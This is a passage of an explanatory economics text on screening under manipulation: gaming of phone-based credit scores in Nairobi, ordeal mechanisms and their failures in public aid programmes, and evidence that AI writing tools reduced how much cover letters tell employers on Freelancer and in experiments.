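Most of this is theory, and a lender who wanted to use it would need to know how easily people can change each item in their data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Nairobi and then tested rules based on the measurements. Kenya suited the study because 27% of adults there had an outstanding digital loan in 2018, and apps that offer such loans often judge applicants by how they use their phones. In one case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and took $30,000 in a day.

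The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded things like the number and timing of their calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans. Instead, the app offered weekly payments in three kinds of "challenge":

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment, so the app recorded their natural behaviour.
- In simple challenges, they got money for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
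- In complex challenges, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high-income earner.

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate how hard each behaviour was to game. They estimated that a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only about two more calls and receive about one more. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. Those who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so the researchers could not observe most of the differences in gaming ability, even though they had surveyed everyone.

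The researchers then built two kinds of rule for the complex challenges. The standard rules used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed that behaviour wouldn't change. The adjusted rules allowed for the gaming they would cause. To predict income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which are harder to manipulate.

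Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the formula and had a calculator that showed how much they would earn for each action. The table gives the typical error in a payment, in dollars, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Expected if people knew the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
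| Actual, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. When the adjusted rule was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method removes 59% of the increase in error caused by disclosure. In the weeks when the formula was secret, the difference between the rules was within the margin of error. Participants were mostly guessing in those weeks, and they changed the rewarded behaviours in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

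The experiment supports giving gameable data less weight, but it is a weak test of how much this matters for lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, which the researchers attribute to a small and fairly similar group observed for a short time. If the other characteristics were as hard to predict, paying everybody the same amount would have given an error of roughly 3.7, lower than under either disclosed rule. The model also greatly overestimated the standard rule's error under gaming, predicting 7.78 when the actual error was 4.64. For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

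The researchers also had to use preliminary cost estimates in the live rules, and some of the earlier rules contained a calculation error. They estimate that the typical live rule still achieved 90% of the improvement their final version would have. Participants could earn only a few dollars a week, so a real borrower who needs a loan may try harder.

A lender may not want to run an experiment for months just to set its weights. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues instead asked people hypothetical questions about what it would take to change their behaviour. For the income challenge with a disclosed formula, their model predicts an error of 3.88 for the standard rule, 3.64 for a rule based on the survey answers and 3.59 for one based on the experiment. Surveys might provide much of the benefit at a lower cost, although nobody faced the survey-based rule in practice.

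Their method can give a gameable behaviour more weight instead of less. This tends to happen when the people who can change the behaviour most easily are also the people the principal is looking for, because a change in the behaviour is then useful evidence, as schooling is in Spence's model. In Nairobi the method could do this only for the small part of gaming ability that was correlated with self-reported technical skill.

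## Public aid behind queues, forms and journeys

An aid agency often learns from a claimant's effort only whether they got through the queue, the form or the journey. That result is the score, and it should reveal need. Some of these hurdles exist for reasons other than screening. Forms also collect information, and queues appear when an agency gives away something scarce. In the United States during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who wanted an early vaccination often had to spend hours on the phone, watch online booking systems or drive to a distant pharmacy. But economists have long argued that an agency might want such hurdles even when it could remove them.

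### The argument for ordeals

The best-known version comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Two people formally qualify for a benefit, but one would gain 100 units of well-being from it and the other only 10. If claiming it requires a wait that reduces anyone's well-being by 11 units, the first person waits and has a net gain of 89, while the second doesn't claim.

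Without the wait, both people would claim and gain 110 between them. The wait leaves them 21 worse off in total, but the agency still has one benefit to give. Imposing the wait is worthwhile if that benefit goes to a third person who would gain 100 from it, or 89 after waiting, but not if the money would do less than 21 units of good elsewhere.

In this example, waiting is equally unpleasant for both people, so the queue sorts them only by how much they gain. More generally, someone who gains v from the benefit and loses c for every hour of waiting will wait for up to v/c hours. The queue selects the needier person as long as v/c is higher for them. With gains of 100 and 10, it fails only if the needier person loses at least ten times as much per hour. Suppose they lose 12 units an hour because standing is painful, and the other person loses 1. The needier person gives up after a little over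 eight hours and the other after ten, so a nine-hour queue gives the benefit to the less needy person.

If each hour of queuing reduces the needier person's gain by only half a unit, an eleven-hour queue leaves them with 94.5. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that hurdles sort people better when they are less of a burden to those who gain more. One of their examples is the requirement that patients be in hospital before Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, will pay for treatment. Seriously ill people usually want to be in hospital anyway. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention an exception, a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, for whom President Reagan had the requirement waived. Another example is requiring menial, low-paid work as a condition of welfare, which is a small burden to people with few other options but deters those with undeclared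 jobs.

Ordeals are the extreme case of a wider argument about restrictions on aid recipients. Suppose a government wants to tax a worker with a wage of 2 and give the money to a worker with a wage of 1, but it sees only their incomes. If the transfer is too generous, the better-paid worker will work less and claim it too. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's numerical example, the transfer can't exceed 1.25 if the low-paid worker earns the 4.375 they would choose. If the government limits recipients' earnings to 3.6, it can raise the transfer to 1.575, and the low-paid worker ends up better off.

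This works because the limit is close to what the low-paid worker would have chosen, so it hurts them only a little, but much further from what the better-paid worker would choose, so it makes claiming much less attractive to them. A queue, however, is a loss to the people the agency wants to help from the first minute, so it has to sort claimants well enough to make up for that.

### A hurdle or a lottery

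An agency with one benefit and two claimants can also toss a coin instead of making them queue. Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, compare the two methods for computer networks that can't charge their users but can make them wait. In a queue, the claimant who values the benefit more has to wait until the other gives up, which leaves a net benefit equal to the difference between their values. If the values are 100 and 10, the net benefit is 90 with the queue and 55 on average with the coin toss. If they are 100 and 50, it is 50 with the queue and 75 with the coin toss. The queue is better only if one value is more than three times the other.

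The same comparison applies to many claimants. Suppose there are places for half of them, everyone finds the hurdle equally burdensome, and the agency makes it just hard enough that half will complete it. The surplus is what recipients gain minus the burden of completing the hurdle, averaged over all claimants. The table shows the surplus for three possible distributions of values, and for a case with places for only one claimant in ten.

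| Claimants' values | Half get a place: hurdle | Half: lottery | One in ten: hurdle | One in ten: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy-tailed, with mean 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the share of claimants with a value above v is (1 + v)^−2, so a few people would gain far more than the rest.

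With evenly spread values, the hurdle has to take effort worth 0.5 to keep half the claimants away. Those who complete it have an average value of 0.75, so after subtracting the effort they gain 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 for lottery winners. In the heavy-tailed case, a hurdle of 0.41 keeps half the claimants away, and those who complete it gain 1.41 on average, compared with 1 for lottery winners.

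The general condition concerns the *hazard rate* of the values, which measures how quickly the remaining claimants drop out as the hurdle gets harder. Suppose the agency raises the hurdle by 0.01. If values are evenly spread, it loses 2% of the people still willing to complete it when the hurdle starts at 0.5 and 10% when it starts at 0.9, so the hazard rate is rising. With exponential values, it loses 1% wherever the hurdle starts, so the rate is constant. In the heavy-tailed case, it loses 2% when the hurdle starts at 0, 1% at 1 and 0.5% at 3, so the rate is falling.

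When the hazard rate rises, most people who complete a hard hurdle value the place only slightly more than the effort it took, so they gain very little. When it falls, many value the place far more than the effort. Hartline and Roughgarden show that, if claimants look alike to the agency, a lottery is best when the hazard rate rises throughout, and giving the places to whoever will bear the greatest burden is best when it falls throughout. Chakravarty and Kaplan's *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments* (2010) and Condorelli's *What money can't buy* (2012) reach similar conclusions.

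Their proofs use the fact that an agency can't help people with a given value without also helping everyone with a higher value, who could behave the same way. The benefit of making a place easier to get for people with value v is therefore the number of people above v divided by the number at v, which is one over the hazard rate. If the hazard rate rises with v, this benefit is greatest for people with the lowest values. The agency would like to favour them, but people with higher values would then pretend to have low ones, so the closest it can get is to treat everyone the same by holding a lottery.

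The table also shows that the choice doesn't depend on how scarce the places are. Chakravarty and Kaplan prove that this holds generally, which is surprising because scarcity is a common argument for queues. But the wrong choice wastes more of the surplus when places are scarcer. When values are evenly spread, a hurdle wastes half of the surplus that a lottery would give if there are places for half the claimants, and nine-tenths if there are places for one in ten.

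An agency can also combine a lottery with a contest of effort. In one of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, two people compete for one place, and most people would gain little from it while a few would gain up to 0.5. A lottery and a contest each give a surplus of 0.167. If the agency limits how much effort can count and draws lots when both people reach the limit, the surplus rises to 0.184. The best limit in this example is one that three quarters of people will work to reach. Effort up to that limit identifies people who hardly want the place, while any further effort would only be competitors outdoing each other. Duke University has used a similar method for basketball tickets, with students waiting over several weeks and a draw among those ahead of a certain point in the line.

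Here a lottery makes the selection worse and is useful only because it saves people the effort, whereas in the models of school admission it improved the selection by discouraging weak applicants. Huang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *A study on allocation rules in booking systems*, tested this in a laboratory where participants could either queue for a booking or do other productive work. The biggest loss under the queue was the work they gave up, and a lottery almost eliminated that loss.

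Who gets a place also depends on what claimants know about the queue. In Hirsch and Tang (2025), when people suddenly learn that a queue is longer than they thought, many try to join at once. Who gets in then depends less on how much they value the place, as in a lottery. Compared with telling people nothing, policies that release such news raise total surplus if the hazard rate is rising and lower it if the rate is falling.

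If claimants differ in ways the agency can see, it can often do better than an equal lottery or a queue. Condorelli finds that when the distribution of claimants' values has a rising hazard rate, the agency should rank people by how much it expects them to value the aid. For example, a housing office that knows large families gain most from a flat could put them first and ask nobody to queue.

### When the hurdle costs some people less

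All these comparisons change if the hurdle is easier for people who gain more. In another of Chakravarty and Kaplan's examples, two people compete for one place and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the hurdle is equally hard for everyone, a contest gives a net benefit of 0.33 and a lottery 0.5. If the hurdle becomes steadily easier as the value rises, and takes almost no effort for people with values near 1, the contest gives 0.56. But a pure contest can be best only if values have no upper limit or some people can clear the hurdle with almost no effort. Chakravarty and Kaplan therefore expect pure contests to be the right choice only rarely.

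Cash benefits are a special case because everyone values $100 at $100, so a hurdle can sort people only if it burdens some more than others. An agency may also value a dollar more when it goes to a poor person. In *Comparison of Screening Devices*, Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024) ask which hurdles work best under these conditions. Their example has equal numbers of poor, middle-income and rich people, and enough money to give two-thirds of them a grant. Here the grant is $100, and the agency counts each dollar kept by a poor person three times, by a middle-income person once, and by a rich person not at all.

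| | Cost per hour, hurdle A | Cost per hour, hurdle B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $8 | $1 |
| Middle-income | $9 | $20 |
| Rich | $10 | $10 |

With hurdle A, the agency has to require ten hours to keep the rich from applying. The money then goes to exactly the right people, but the poor keep only $20 each and the middle-income group $10. With hurdle B, requiring five hours keeps out only the middle-income group. This hurdle could be a weekday visit to an office, which is a problem for employees but not for business owners who choose their own hours. The rich get the grant, but the poor keep $95 each.

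By the agency's own measure, hurdle A is worth $23 per person, hurdle B $95 and a lottery $89, compared with $133 under perfect information. Hurdle A is by far the worst method even though it selects recipients perfectly. Two things matter, which Yang and colleagues call *targeting effectiveness* (whether the aid reaches the right people) and *rent provision* (how much recipients have left after the hurdle). Studies of aid programmes usually measure who gets the money, and Yang and colleagues point out that these studies have overlooked how differences in how burdensome a hurdle is affect what recipients keep.

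Making a hurdle more pleasant doesn't necessarily help recipients. Suppose a grant is worth $60, and an hour of queuing costs poor people the equivalent of $1 and better-off people $3. The agency can fund only the poor, so it makes the queue long enough to deter everyone else.

| Change | Hours needed | Cost to a poor claimant | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $20 | $40 |
| Queuing becomes half as costly for everyone | 40 | $20 | $40 |
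| Everyone saves a fee of 50 cents an hour | 24 | $12 | $48 |
| Anyone can pay a stand-in $2 an hour | 30 | $30 | $30 |

If the hourly cost of queuing halves for everyone, the queue becomes twice as long. Cutting that cost by 50 cents an hour halves it for the poor but barely changes it for better-off people, so the agency can tell the two groups apart with less hardship. Allowing stand-ins has the opposite effect, since only better-off people will hire them. Yang and colleagues also show that adding a second hurdle whose burden is unrelated to need makes recipients of cash worse off overall, as does letting people choose between the two hurdles.

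### Agencies that can also charge

Many principals can set prices as well as hurdles. In *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, Yang (2025) asks when they should do without hurdles. The paper starts from Joseph Stiglitz's story about an insurer whose office is on the fifth floor of a building without a lift, so that only people with strong hearts would apply.

In Yang's version, the insurer sells full cover to high-risk customers and cheaper partial cover to low-risk ones. It would like to make the partial cover more generous, but then high-risk customers would buy it too. If buyers of partial cover had to climb stairs, which is harder for high-risk people, the insurer could make it more generous without attracting them. If buyers had to wait in line instead, and high-risk people minded waiting less because they were more likely to be unemployed, the wait would deter low-risk customers more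 than high-risk ones.

Yang proves that, under fairly general conditions, a principal who can set prices should drop the hurdles if people who value the product more also tend to find the hurdles easier. Without prices, that is roughly the condition under which a hurdle works well. Prices already favour people who value the product most. A hurdle is then useful mainly for keeping them from taking the cheaper offer meant for others, and for that it must be harder for them. So an employer with no competitors doesn't need to require costly schooling, even if able workers find both school and the job easier. When employers compete, as in Spence's model, schooling can still be a signal.

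Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that governments would do better to add restrictions, and even ordeals, to taxes and cash transfers. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows when ordeals don't help. A hurdle can be worthwhile only if it makes take-up of the benefit more elastic, meaning more responsive at the margin. A form that reduced the value of a benefit by the same proportion for everybody would fail this test, so the government should drop it.

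If the people an agency most wants to help also value the good most, a price takes the most money from them. Yang and colleagues show that a hurdle that hardly burdens them can then work better than a price, even when the agency would share the revenue from the price equally among everybody.

### Hurdles that found the right people

The best-known field experiment is reported in *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016). Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme, which pays very poor families, uses a test based on the assets a household owns. In some of the 400 villages, officials visited households and automatically enrolled those that passed. In others, households had to apply before officials gave them the same test. The villages were randomly assigned to the two methods, so any difference in who received the money came from the method.

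Beneficiaries were much poorer where people had to apply, with consumption per head about a fifth lower. According to *Targeting the poor*, a report on the wider project, this method also had lower administrative costs. But placing some application sites further away reduced the number of applicants without improving the targeting.

An earlier draft, *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, explains why making aid harder to get can screen out either richer or poorer people. An hour spent applying costs a richer person more in lost earnings, but losing a smaller sum may hurt a poor person more. A long journey may also be easier for a family with a motorbike than for one that has to walk.

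Alatas and colleagues estimate that most of the improvement came from better-off households who didn't apply because they expected to fail the asset test. Suppose the transfer is worth 100 to every household, an application costs 10, and poor households have a 60% chance of passing while better-off ones have a 5% chance. Poor households can expect to gain 50 by applying and better-off ones to lose 5, so only the poor apply, even though the cost is the same for both groups. Doubling the cost can then only discourage poor households, because the better-off already don't apply. An application can therefore sort people well when a reasonably accurate test follows it, and a very small hurdle may be enough.

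A small hurdle can work well for screening out people who won't use a product. In 2016, Pascaline Dupas and three colleagues reported on an experiment in Kenya that gave families free chlorine for treating their drinking water. Some families had to redeem a voucher every month to get it. The voucher requirement reduced the amount of chlorine handed out by 60 percentage points, but the share of families with chlorine in their stored water fell by only one point. Nearly all the families who didn't redeem their vouchers wouldn't have used the chlorine, so it had almost no value to them and even a short errand was too much trouble.

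### Hurdles that didn't

American studies are less reassuring. In 2019, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of Social Security Administration field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. They compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose office closed later. After a closure, the number of disability recipients in the surrounding area fell by 16% and stayed lower, while applications fell by only 10%. The people who gave up were therefore more likely than other applicants to have qualified, which is the opposite of what an ordeal is meant to do.

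The declines were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. Crowding at the offices that stayed open mattered more than longer journeys. Some people could apply online, but Yang and colleagues note that the forms are complicated and that applicants who phone or visit an office can get help from an officer. Closing an office therefore removes help for people who struggle with forms, as well as adding a journey.

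Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) made it easier to get food assistance and found a pattern closer to Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument. They studied 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for the assistance but weren't receiving it. After nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter and reminders saying they were likely to qualify, and 18% of those also offered help with the application. The extra people who enrolled because of the contact were healthier and received lower benefits than those who enrolled without it, so the usual process had been favouring people in greater need.

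That doesn't settle whether the process was good. The letters alone nearly doubled enrolment without shortening the form, so many people had stayed away because they didn't know they qualified. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument assumes that people who don't claim have compared the gain with the trouble and found it too small. If people underestimate the gain, a hurdle can turn away someone who would have benefited a lot.

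In 2025, Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner reported on a Massachusetts health insurance programme for low-income people that had stopped automatically enrolling those who qualified but hadn't chosen a plan. Once these people had to take one more step to enrol, enrolment fell by a third. The people who no longer enrolled were younger, healthier and poorer than those who still did.

A healthy person gains less from insurance, so by the usual argument the extra step worked. But it saved the programme little. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the benefit costs the agency the same whoever receives it, whereas insurance costs less to provide to a healthy person, so turning them away may save no more than they lose. Suppose cover is worth $900 a year to a healthy person and costs the insurer $600, and is worth $9,000 to a sick person and costs $8,000. A hurdle that keeps out only the healthy person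 loses $300 of value, even though that person gains less from cover than the sick person does.

Work requirements, which Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested as a mild ordeal, have also targeted aid poorly. In 2023, Colin Gray and colleagues studied a rule in Virginia that limited food assistance for adults without dependants unless they worked enough hours. It stopped applying at age 50, so they compared people just under and just over that age. The rule reduced participation by 53% among those it covered, had no detectable effect on employment, and removed a disproportionate number of homeless people. Homeless people may have no phone, no address for official letters and no way to prove their hours, even if menial work itself would be a light burden because they have few other ways to spend the day.

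Arkansas introduced a similar rule for Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost their cover within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people affected by the rule and found that more than 95% already met it or should have been exempt. Many hadn't heard of it or weren't sure whether it applied to them. The main hurdle was reporting, which at first could only be done through a website, and whether people managed it was a very poor guide to who was working. A federal law passed in 2025 set January 2027 as the date for most states to introduce work requirements in Medicaid. The design of their reporting systems may matter more than the number of hours they require.

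### When hardship makes the form harder

Many of these failures occur because the problems that make someone need help also make the hurdle harder for them. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 to a person with severe depression and 30 to a person with mild back pain. If the distress of filling in a long form is equivalent to a loss of 120 for the first person and 10 for the second, only the person with back pain applies. The form would have sorted them correctly if its burden had been the same for both, at any level between 30 and 100.

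Hardship can also make applying for aid impossible, not just unpleasant. Making the benefit more generous won't help a claimant who can't read the form or leave a sick child to stand in a queue. An agency that looks only at the people who completed the process will miss this group.

Some psychologists argue that poverty leaves people with less attention for filling in forms. In 2013, Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that sugarcane farmers in India did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it. But in 2016, Leandro Carvalho and two colleagues compared low-income Americans just before and just after payday and found no difference on similar tests. A few days without money may affect reasoning less than months of shortage, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the mixed evidence makes this a weaker objection to forms than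 illiteracy, illness or a lack of transport.

Whether a hurdle suits a programme therefore depends on what makes people need help. Waiting is a reasonable test of who wants free chlorine, because wanting clean water doesn't make it harder to collect a bottle. It is a poor test for disability benefits, because disability can make it harder to wait. A hurdle can also screen well for one kind of need and badly for another within the same programme. In Massachusetts, the extra step kept out both healthy people and poor people.

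The agency can try to make applying easier for the people the process wrongly keeps out, as long as it can find them. In 2012, Eric Bettinger and colleagues reported an experiment in which an American tax preparation company helped low-income families fill in the federal form for student aid. The company already had most of the information from their tax returns, so the help took only a few minutes. Among high-school seniors whose parents got the help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of the others. Families who were told about the aid they could get, but weren't helped with the form, did no better than those who received neither. Information wasn't enough for these families, unlike the elderly people in Pennsylvania. A large share of the people the form had been keeping out were ones the aid was meant for.

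## Cover letters before and after AI writing tools

Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take some time and thought, so employers could learn something from whether an applicant had bothered. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a fluent letter for any job in seconds.

Much of the evidence on what employers lost comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people hire workers for short jobs such as building a website. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) both use its internal records. Workers answer a job post with a bid, which is the price they would charge, and a short written proposal that serves as a cover letter.

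### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets from $30 to $250. To measure tailoring, they had a language model compare proposals with the job post and score them 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four, such as good English and relevant experience, didn't depend on writing a new letter for each job. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

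They measured effort as the time between a worker opening the post and sending the application, which they could calculate for 60% of applications from before ChatGPT. The average was about a minute and a half, and 78% took less than two minutes.

Two more minutes per bid seems too little to separate good workers from bad ones, but workers send many bids for each job they get. In Cui and colleagues' data from early 2023, only about one bid in 170 led to an offer, so two more minutes on every bid would add over five hours of unpaid work for each offer.

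Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150. Tailoring explains this effect, because scores for qualities such as good English and relevant experience made no detectable difference to hiring.

Employers had good reason to care about tailoring. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher. Among hired workers, those who spent twice as long on the proposal were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

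Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model in the style of Spence's, in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They estimate a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the worker's ability, so the scores account for roughly 30% of the variation in ability. Reputation, country and the other things employers could see account for only about 3%. These figures depend on the model, because the researchers inferred ability from workers' bids and the time they spent, rather than by testing their coding.

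### When a letter becomes cheap for everyone

In the simplest example of Spence's model, schooling was half as costly for able workers as for others, and employers could tell the two groups apart by setting any standard between 1 and 2. If the signal were a cover letter and a writing tool cut both groups' costs to a tenth, employers could still tell them apart by raising the standard to between 10 and 20. Able applicants would then bear the same cost as before, just as a queue grew twice as long when waiting became half as costly.

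But there is a limit to how well a letter can be tailored. If the best possible letter has a quality of 2 on this scale, writing it now takes effort worth 0.2 to a less able applicant and 0.1 to an able one. Both will write it for a raise of 1, so employers get equally good letters from everyone and learn nothing from them. A signal that becomes easier to produce can therefore stay informative only if employers can ask for more of it.

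The change was less complete on Freelancer. In April 2023, the platform introduced its own one-click tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. By spring 2024, proposals written with this tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower rather than higher.

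| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Bid cut worth as much as one standard deviation | $26 | $15 |

Scores for the letters varied more than before, presumably because only some workers used AI. But a higher score no longer went with a better chance of a five-star rating. Time spent still did, so careful workers were still the better ones to hire, though employers could no longer recognise them by their letters. Employers still gave some weight to tailoring, as the $15 shows.

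### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing cover letters alone by removing them from their model of the market before ChatGPT. In this simulation, workers compete only on price, and employers see only their bids and records. Employers then hire workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Price competition makes the loss of cover letters as a signal more harmful, because more able workers tend to need slightly higher pay to take a job. If the most able workers were also the cheapest, employers could find them by choosing the lowest bid, and losing the letters would hardly matter.

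Wages in the simulation fall by 5%, which roughly compensates employers for the poorer work they get. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, even though they no longer spend time writing, and employers gain less than 1%. Total surplus falls by only 1%. Losing cover letters therefore harms able workers much more than the market as a whole.

### What changed in 2023

Cui and colleagues studied the introduction of Freelancer's writing tool using 5.8 million bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Everyone with a higher-priced membership got access on the same day, so the researchers compared changes in those workers' proposals with changes in other workers' proposals. Employers couldn't see who had the tool or had used it.

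Tailoring was measured by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, with rarer words counting for more. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, but workers with access used it for fewer than one bid in five. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored improved the most.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Before the new tool arrived, workers who would get access sent about 19 bids per active week, compared with two for the others, although both groups tailored their proposals about equally. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, a stronger model, a month before the tool, and the researchers had to assume that its effect had settled by the time the tool arrived. The effect on tailoring holds up under fairly large departures from their assumptions. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a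 callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5%, but this result is fragile.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers discounted proposals from the tool the most, by about 70%, but they also discounted other proposals by 36%. People who still wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for them. Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous few months cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while other employers cut it by just over a quarter.

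Employers turned to workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay, or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result looks more reassuring than Galdin and Silbert's. Cui and colleagues counted how many jobs employers filled, whereas the main harm in Galdin and Silbert's simulation is to abler workers who no longer get those jobs. Employers can fill as many jobs as before with less able people. Even the simulation without letters reduces hiring by only 1.5%, which would be hard to notice in weekly data. Hiring also changed little in Galdin and Silbert's records, where employers filled jobs after ChatGPT at 97% of the earlier rate.

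The simulation also removes letters completely, while in 2023 the tool wrote only about one in six proposals and tailoring still mattered somewhat. Cui and colleagues suggest that reputation partly replaced the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that reputation is a poor substitute, since visible records contain so little information about ability. Neither study could directly measure the ability of the people hired after the change, so the disagreement is unresolved.

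Both datasets are also old. Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023, and Galdin and Silbert's end in July 2024. Writing tools have improved a great deal since then, so letters are probably even less informative now, though employers have also had more time to adapt.

### Whom the tool helps

Much of the difficulty in interpreting cover letters written with AI tools comes from differences in how much applicants benefit from them, just as differences in gaming ability make credit scores harder to interpret. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that the effect of these tools depends on whether experts or non-experts benefit more.

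In the model, a letter's quality is the sum of the applicant's expertise, the boost from the tool, some effort and luck. Suppose expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2. The table shows how much of the difference in expertise an employer can infer from the letters.

| Effect of the tool | Correlation between expertise and boost | Share of differences in expertise that letters reveal |
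|---|---|---|
| No tool, or the same boost for everyone | – | 50% |
| Helps non-experts more | −0.35 | 8% |
| Unrelated to expertise | 0 | 25% |
| Helps experts somewhat more | 0.35 | 45% |
| Helps experts much more | 0.71 | 67% |

Employers learn more with the tool than without it only if the correlation is above about 0.44. It isn't enough for the tool to help experts slightly more, because the boost also varies between people for reasons unrelated to expertise. The theoretical exception is a tool that helps non-experts so much that experts reliably write the worse letters, which Cowgill and colleagues think is unlikely.

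They tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Half the study covered job applications in data science and consulting, and the other half start-up ideas in retail and education. Each writer wrote one pitch in a field they had worked in and one in a field they hadn't, then revised both with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field knew which pitches had been revised with ChatGPT, and estimated how likely it was that the writer had worked in that field.

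Pitches written with ChatGPT got slightly higher ratings and differed less from one another. Cowgill and colleagues report that evaluators did not judge more of the writers to be experts, but were 4% to 9% less accurate at telling which ones were.

This result is fairly weak. It comes from logarithmic measures, which give more weight to changes among small errors, while the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. The evaluators were also inaccurate even without ChatGPT, since always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.25. They mainly became less confident. They were confidently right about 22% of pitches without ChatGPT and 19% with it, and they were also confidently wrong a little less often.

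Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts, and errors rose by about 17% on the logarithmic measure. Among writers from other countries, such as Poland and Mexico, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about as much. The difference between the groups was not significant on a second measure. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education knows the field's English terms, even if their general English is poor, and can therefore get more out of ChatGPT than a newcomer can.

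*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes a similar pattern in an informal test with pictures. The video maker Cleo Abram and a professional artist each made art with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. The tool helped both, but the artist knew what to ask for and gained much more.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found the opposite pattern among students in the Netherlands. In the spring of 2024, they had 137 students write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants gained the most.

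The better letters didn't lead to more interview invitations. Recruiters cared mainly about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT improved standard parts such as the introduction. It didn't improve the explanation of why the applicant wanted the job, although students repeatedly asked it for help with this. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39%, but it also used longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall. The students used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now, so current models may be able to improve the part about motivation too.

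Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 recruiters, who were no better than chance at recognising which students had used ChatGPT. When told who had used it, the recruiters gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it and were more likely to invite the students who wrote them. Honest labels would therefore restore some of the reward for writing well, but applicants who used AI would have no reason to admit it. Using a model based on their results, the researchers estimate that AI-written letters reduce hiring efficiency by up to 0.8%, similar to the 1% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

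### Why hiring falls back on records

Qian and Yu found that employers gain less from reading applications when applicants differ more in how well they can polish them.

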